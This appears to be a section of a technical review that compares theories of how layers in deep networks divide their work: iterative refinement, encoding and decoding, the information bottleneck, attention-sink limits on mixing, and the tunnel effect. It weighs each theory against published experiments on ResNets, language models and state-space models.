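A looped transformer improves its answer by running the same layers again. According to one older theory of depth, ordinary residual networks improve their answers in much the same way, except that each layer has its own weights.

### Iterative refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber started from the fact that residual image classifiers survive the loss of almost any block. If every block built new features out of the previous block's features, removing one should ruin the input to the next. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed instead that a run of successive blocks estimates the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the rest improve it. If a_k is a feature's value after block k and A is the value it is heading for, then

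E[a_k − A] = 0,

where E is the average over inputs. Every estimate is right on average, and only its spread shrinks. New kinds of features appear where the network changes the dimensions of its representation, which a ResNet does at a few points.

In a 50-layer ResNet with four such runs of blocks, the average error over 5,000 images was close to zero in the first three runs, and the spread shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence, because A is probably the output of the last block in the run, and even a random walk gets closer to its own endpoint with every step.

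Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked out which way the steps should point. If F_j is what block j adds to the stream h_j, and the steps are small, the final loss is approximately

L(h_L) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j,

with the sum running over the blocks from i onwards. Training lowers the left-hand side, which pushes the products on the right below zero. Each block should therefore move the vector in a direction that reduces the loss. In four ResNets trained on small photographs, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative at every block, and most negative in the later ones.

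The early blocks behaved differently. In two of the four networks, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as the one it received, and removing it was catastrophic. In the other two, which have extra convolutions between groups of blocks, no single block was critical. All four have a convolution before the first block, so a separate input layer does not by itself make the first block dispensable.

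The refinement theory predicts that representations change gradually and that middle layers can be deleted with little harm, and both are true of most residual networks. It also predicts no sharp boundaries in a transformer, because the residual stream usually keeps the same width. But Jacobs and colleagues found that a vision transformer's performance collapsed when they replaced a layer with one from a different group. Refinement may describe what happens within a group of layers without explaining why the groups exist.

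*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn a token's vector by nearly 90 degrees, while most layers in between turn it by similar, much smaller angles. About 0.4 per cent of tokens hardly turn in the middle layers. Those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which often carry massive activations. In deeper Pythia models, the angles in the middle layers shrink roughly in proportion to 1/depth, so extra layers seem to split the same work into smaller steps.

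However, successive updates point in almost unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path to an answer. Liu and colleagues think the layers make separate attempts at the same contribution, and that their errors partly cancel. If each of ℓ layers makes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the total error is about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/ℓ. In a fully trained network that followed a smooth path, this part would typically fall much faster, as 1/ℓ³. A fit to about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. This favours the error-cancelling explanation, but not conclusively, because small networks trained on smooth problems also gave an exponent near 1 when their training was incomplete.

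The cancellation between neighbouring layers fits neither version well. Patrawala and colleagues measured an average cosine of about −0.2 between the contributions of adjacent layers in Llama 3 and four other model families, whereas independent attempts should give roughly zero. Overshooting could produce a negative cosine. With the loss x²/2 and steps of 1.5 times the gradient, x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25, so consecutive steps point in opposite directions while the loss keeps falling. Patrawala and colleagues prefer the explanation that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. Their interventions show that a layer adjusts its correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution, which fits both explanations. GPT-2 and Phi don't show the cancellation, so it can't be a general property of residual layers.

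### Encoding and decoding

Valeriani and colleagues compared ESM-2 and iGPT to autoencoders, and the encoding-and-decoding account extends that comparison to networks in general. If a network is trained to predict raw detail, its late layers must turn an abstract description back into that detail, so abstract properties become harder to read from them. If it is trained to predict a label, it has no detail to rebuild, and abstract properties should be easiest to read from the last layers. The argument does not depend on attention or residual connections.

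The best tests compare models with the same architecture but different training targets. In speech encoders trained to recover acoustic features, the later layers become more similar to the input again. This happens less in encoders trained to predict cluster labels, and fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 on transcription removes the effect. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts.

MAE, an image model trained to fill in hidden patches, reconstructs them with a separate decoder that is discarded after training. This may explain why its accuracy rose through its last layer, which would otherwise look like a counterexample. BEiT has no such decoder, and its accuracy peaked well before its last layer when measured with a linear classifier, though not with an attention probe.

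Next-token prediction is an awkward case because the next token is a specific detail that the input doesn't contain. The last layers should therefore lose abstract information without returning to the input. Word-sense probes, sentence embeddings and Hoang and colleagues' retrieval probes do get worse towards the end, but Cheng and colleagues' grammatical and semantic probes stayed near their maximum.

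The theory also needs qualifying for caption-trained encoders. A caption is an abstract target, yet Perception Encoder's last layers are poor at tracking objects. One could reply that these layers are strong only at what helps with captions, but that reduces the theory to little more than the claim that last layers suit their target. The theory would be more informative if researchers ranked targets by abstractness before looking at the layers. The two versions of HuBERT come close to such a test, since both predict cluster labels and the version with cruder acoustic labels peaked earlier.

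### The information bottleneck

Let I(X;T) be the mutual information between the input X and a layer's representation T. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that training drives each layer towards the lowest possible value of

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where Y is the correct output and β sets how much prediction is worth relative to compression. An ideal layer keeps what helps to predict Y and discards the rest. They trained networks of up to seven small layers to classify 4,096 patterns, and sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins to estimate the information. Information about the label rose quickly, and then information about the input fell slowly for most of the training.

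Those two phases occur over training time. The claim that middle layers discard noise, which Skean and colleagues make about decoders, moves the idea to depth, where the theory makes a stricter prediction. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …,

where H(X) is the entropy of the input. Information about the input can never come back. A profile that falls in the middle and then recovers, like the compression valley, must therefore be a profile of something else.

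A more basic objection is that this information need not fall at all. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network without internal noise gives different inputs different vectors, except in special cases, so each vector still identifies its input however close it is to another. I(X;T) is then constant for a finite set of inputs and infinite for continuous ones. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, the constant is ln 4,096, or about 8.3, and the estimates approached this value as the bins became finer. With coarse bins, inputs of the same class had moved close enough together to share a bin, and the earlier experiments had measured this clustering.

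Bin size also complicates the dispute over compression in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in these networks. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argued in response that fixed bins underestimate compression, and found more of it with bins that adapt to each layer's activity.

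Strictly speaking, the middle layers of a decoder discard no information about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that with random starting weights and smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors, both before training and after any finite number of gradient steps. There were no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a single layer's vectors, provided it has the vector at every position.

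*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter language model first gained information about its output during training and then lost information about its input. The exact amount of information about the input could not have fallen, so the paper's estimate probably reflects clustering too.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) raises another objection by showing that successive layers of a classifier that makes no errors cannot trade prediction against compression. This objection applies less to language, because it assumes that the input determines the answer, whereas a text can continue in many ways.

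A weaker version of the theory concerns usable information, meaning what a simple decoder can recover. Spiridonov and colleagues tried to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output in nine image networks. In seven of them, excluding layers that process single pixels, they recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer but only 10 to 40 per cent at the last. Recovery depended more consistently on how many input directions a layer had to compress into its output channels than on depth, and layers with enough channels lost almost nothing at any depth. A transformer's residual stream normally has no such narrowing. Usable information can also return after it is lost, as it does in ESM-2, so the weaker version does not make the prediction that most clearly separates the bottleneck theory from the encoding and decoding theory.

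### Limits on mixing

Attention takes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or non-linear functions, all tokens approach their common average exponentially fast with depth. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks protect real transformers from a milder form of this convergence. In one head they examined, the vector that attention reads from the first token is very short, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends to that token.

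They also derived a limit on how strongly a change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

‖∂v_j / ∂v_i‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ (ᾱ₁ · ᾱ₂ · … · ᾱ_L).

The sum runs over all routes from i to j, and C limits how much a layer can amplify a change. Each ᾱ is the weight of one step, which is the attention summed over the heads plus a term for staying at the same token. Attention on the first token is not available for routes between other tokens. Deeper models and longer contexts have more routes, so they should need stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80 per cent of heads put an average of at least 0.3 of their attention on the first token. When Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens if they had removed the start-of-text marker.

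The argument does not imply a particular depth at which mixing should stop. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues added one by placing the reduced mixing after the first fifth of the network. One of Barbero and colleagues' own examples is in Gemma's first layer, where a head responds to a preceding apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Mixing does not stop altogether in the middle layers, since Falcon-H1 lost all its mathematics accuracy when attention was removed from its middle blocks.

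Two of Sun and colleagues' training experiments give conflicting evidence about the theory. Adding a gate that can scale down each head nearly removed the sinks without hurting prediction, as one would expect if a head needs some way of doing nothing. But sinks also weakened when the loss covered only long-context predictions, where the theory would suggest stronger sinks.

Mamba also mixes tokens, through its running state. Without attention it needs some other brake, or its tokens should grow alike with depth. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) reports growing similarity, using

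E = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖² / [2(N − 1) Σ ‖x_i‖²],

where the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs of N different tokens. E is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular vectors of equal length. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba it falls rapidly in the deeper layers, and faster than in a transformer of the same size. The comparison with the transformer is unsafe because one massive activation can keep E high. If the first vector has length 100 and the other 100 vectors are identical, with length 1 and at right angles to it, E is still 0.99.

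Hoang and colleagues' experiment with random weights is more informative. Training raised the final effective rank of transformers, which suggests that it counteracts a collapse, as the theory requires. But training lowered the final effective rank of state-space models, so their late compression does not look like unwanted averaging that training failed to prevent.

### Equal progress in every layer

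He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report a regularity that seems to leave no room for stages. At each layer they fitted a linear regression from a token's vector to the next token's number in the vocabulary, x, and computed the share of variance it failed to explain:

PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)²,

where x̂ is the regression's estimate and x̄ the average. This "prediction residual" shrinks by about the same factor ρ at every layer,

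PR_ℓ ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) · PR₁.

The logarithm of PR fell almost linearly with layer number in a range of transformers, in RWKV and in Mamba, with correlations between −0.983 and −0.997. In Pythia-1B, this pattern emerged after roughly 8,000 training steps. In BERT, it did not appear for next-token prediction and was noisy for masked-token prediction.

The measure is strange because it counts a guess of 5,001 as nearly perfect when the answer is 5,000, even if the two tokens have nothing in common. Tokenizers tend to give common tokens lower vocabulary numbers, so the regression may partly be predicting how common the next token is. When He and Su shuffled the numbers, the residual still fell with depth but the law became unclear. For each model, they also chose whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. The total change in the residual can also be small. GPT-1 has 12 layers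 and a ρ of 0.993, so its residual falls by only about 7 per cent from first layer to last. With so small a change, a straight line would fit about as well as an exponential.

The steady fall in the residual is credible, since the tuned lens also showed gradual improvement in transformers, Mamba and RWKV. It suggests that a decoder makes progress on its prediction before the midpoint, contrary to one reading of the logit lens. Layers could still do different jobs, because an early layer that joins "po" to "or" and a late layer that promotes a likely next word could reduce the residual by the same factor. The steady fall also doesn't rule out late sharpening, because the residual doesn't measure how narrow the output distribution is.

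### The tunnel effect

In some image classifiers, progress is very uneven across layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on every layer of networks trained to classify small photographs. In a 19-layer VGG trained on ten classes, the probes reached 95 per cent of the final accuracy by layer 7. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

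The tunnel layers add little to how easily a probe can read the class, but they still change the representation. In the VGG and a plain MLP, images of the same class drew together, and the number of directions in use fell to about the number of classes. Probes for unfamiliar classes usually worked best just before the tunnel and then got worse. The weights in the tunnel changed little during training, yet resetting them to their starting values did serious damage.

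The last layers are strong for the classes in training and weak for others, which limits what the encoding and decoding theory can explain about labels. Krishna Kumar's vision transformers, by contrast, gained much of their accuracy in late layers. This may be because they had 1,000 classes to separate, since Masarczyk and colleagues found shorter tunnels when there were more classes. He also probed only the CLS token, which may receive the class information late.

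### Where the predictions differ most

The theories differ most clearly in their predictions about how much input detail can still be read from layers near the output, and about what happens when a network gets more layers.

| Theory | Input detail near the output | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | no firm prediction | smaller steps in the middle |
| Encoding and decoding | returns if the target is raw detail, not if it is a label | no firm prediction |
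| Information bottleneck | never increases, whatever the target | faster training |
| Limits on mixing | no firm prediction | stronger attention sinks |

The evidence on input detail from the protein and speech models fits the encoding-and-decoding theory better than the bottleneck theory, if "detail" means what a probe or a nearest-neighbour search can find.

Masarczyk and colleagues' results on added layers bear on refinement. Plain MLPs of different depths all finished extracting the class by about layer 4, and VGGs with 16 and 19 layers both finished by layer 7, so the extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. But an 18-layer ResNet took 13 layers to finish, and a 34-layer one took 20. Residual networks seem to spread the same work over more layers, as the shrinking angles in Pythia also suggest. Two ResNets are weak evidence, and each also changes its dimensions at several points. A transformer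 classifier trained at several depths would be a better test, because its residual stream keeps one width, so any boundary between groups of layers would have to come from training.
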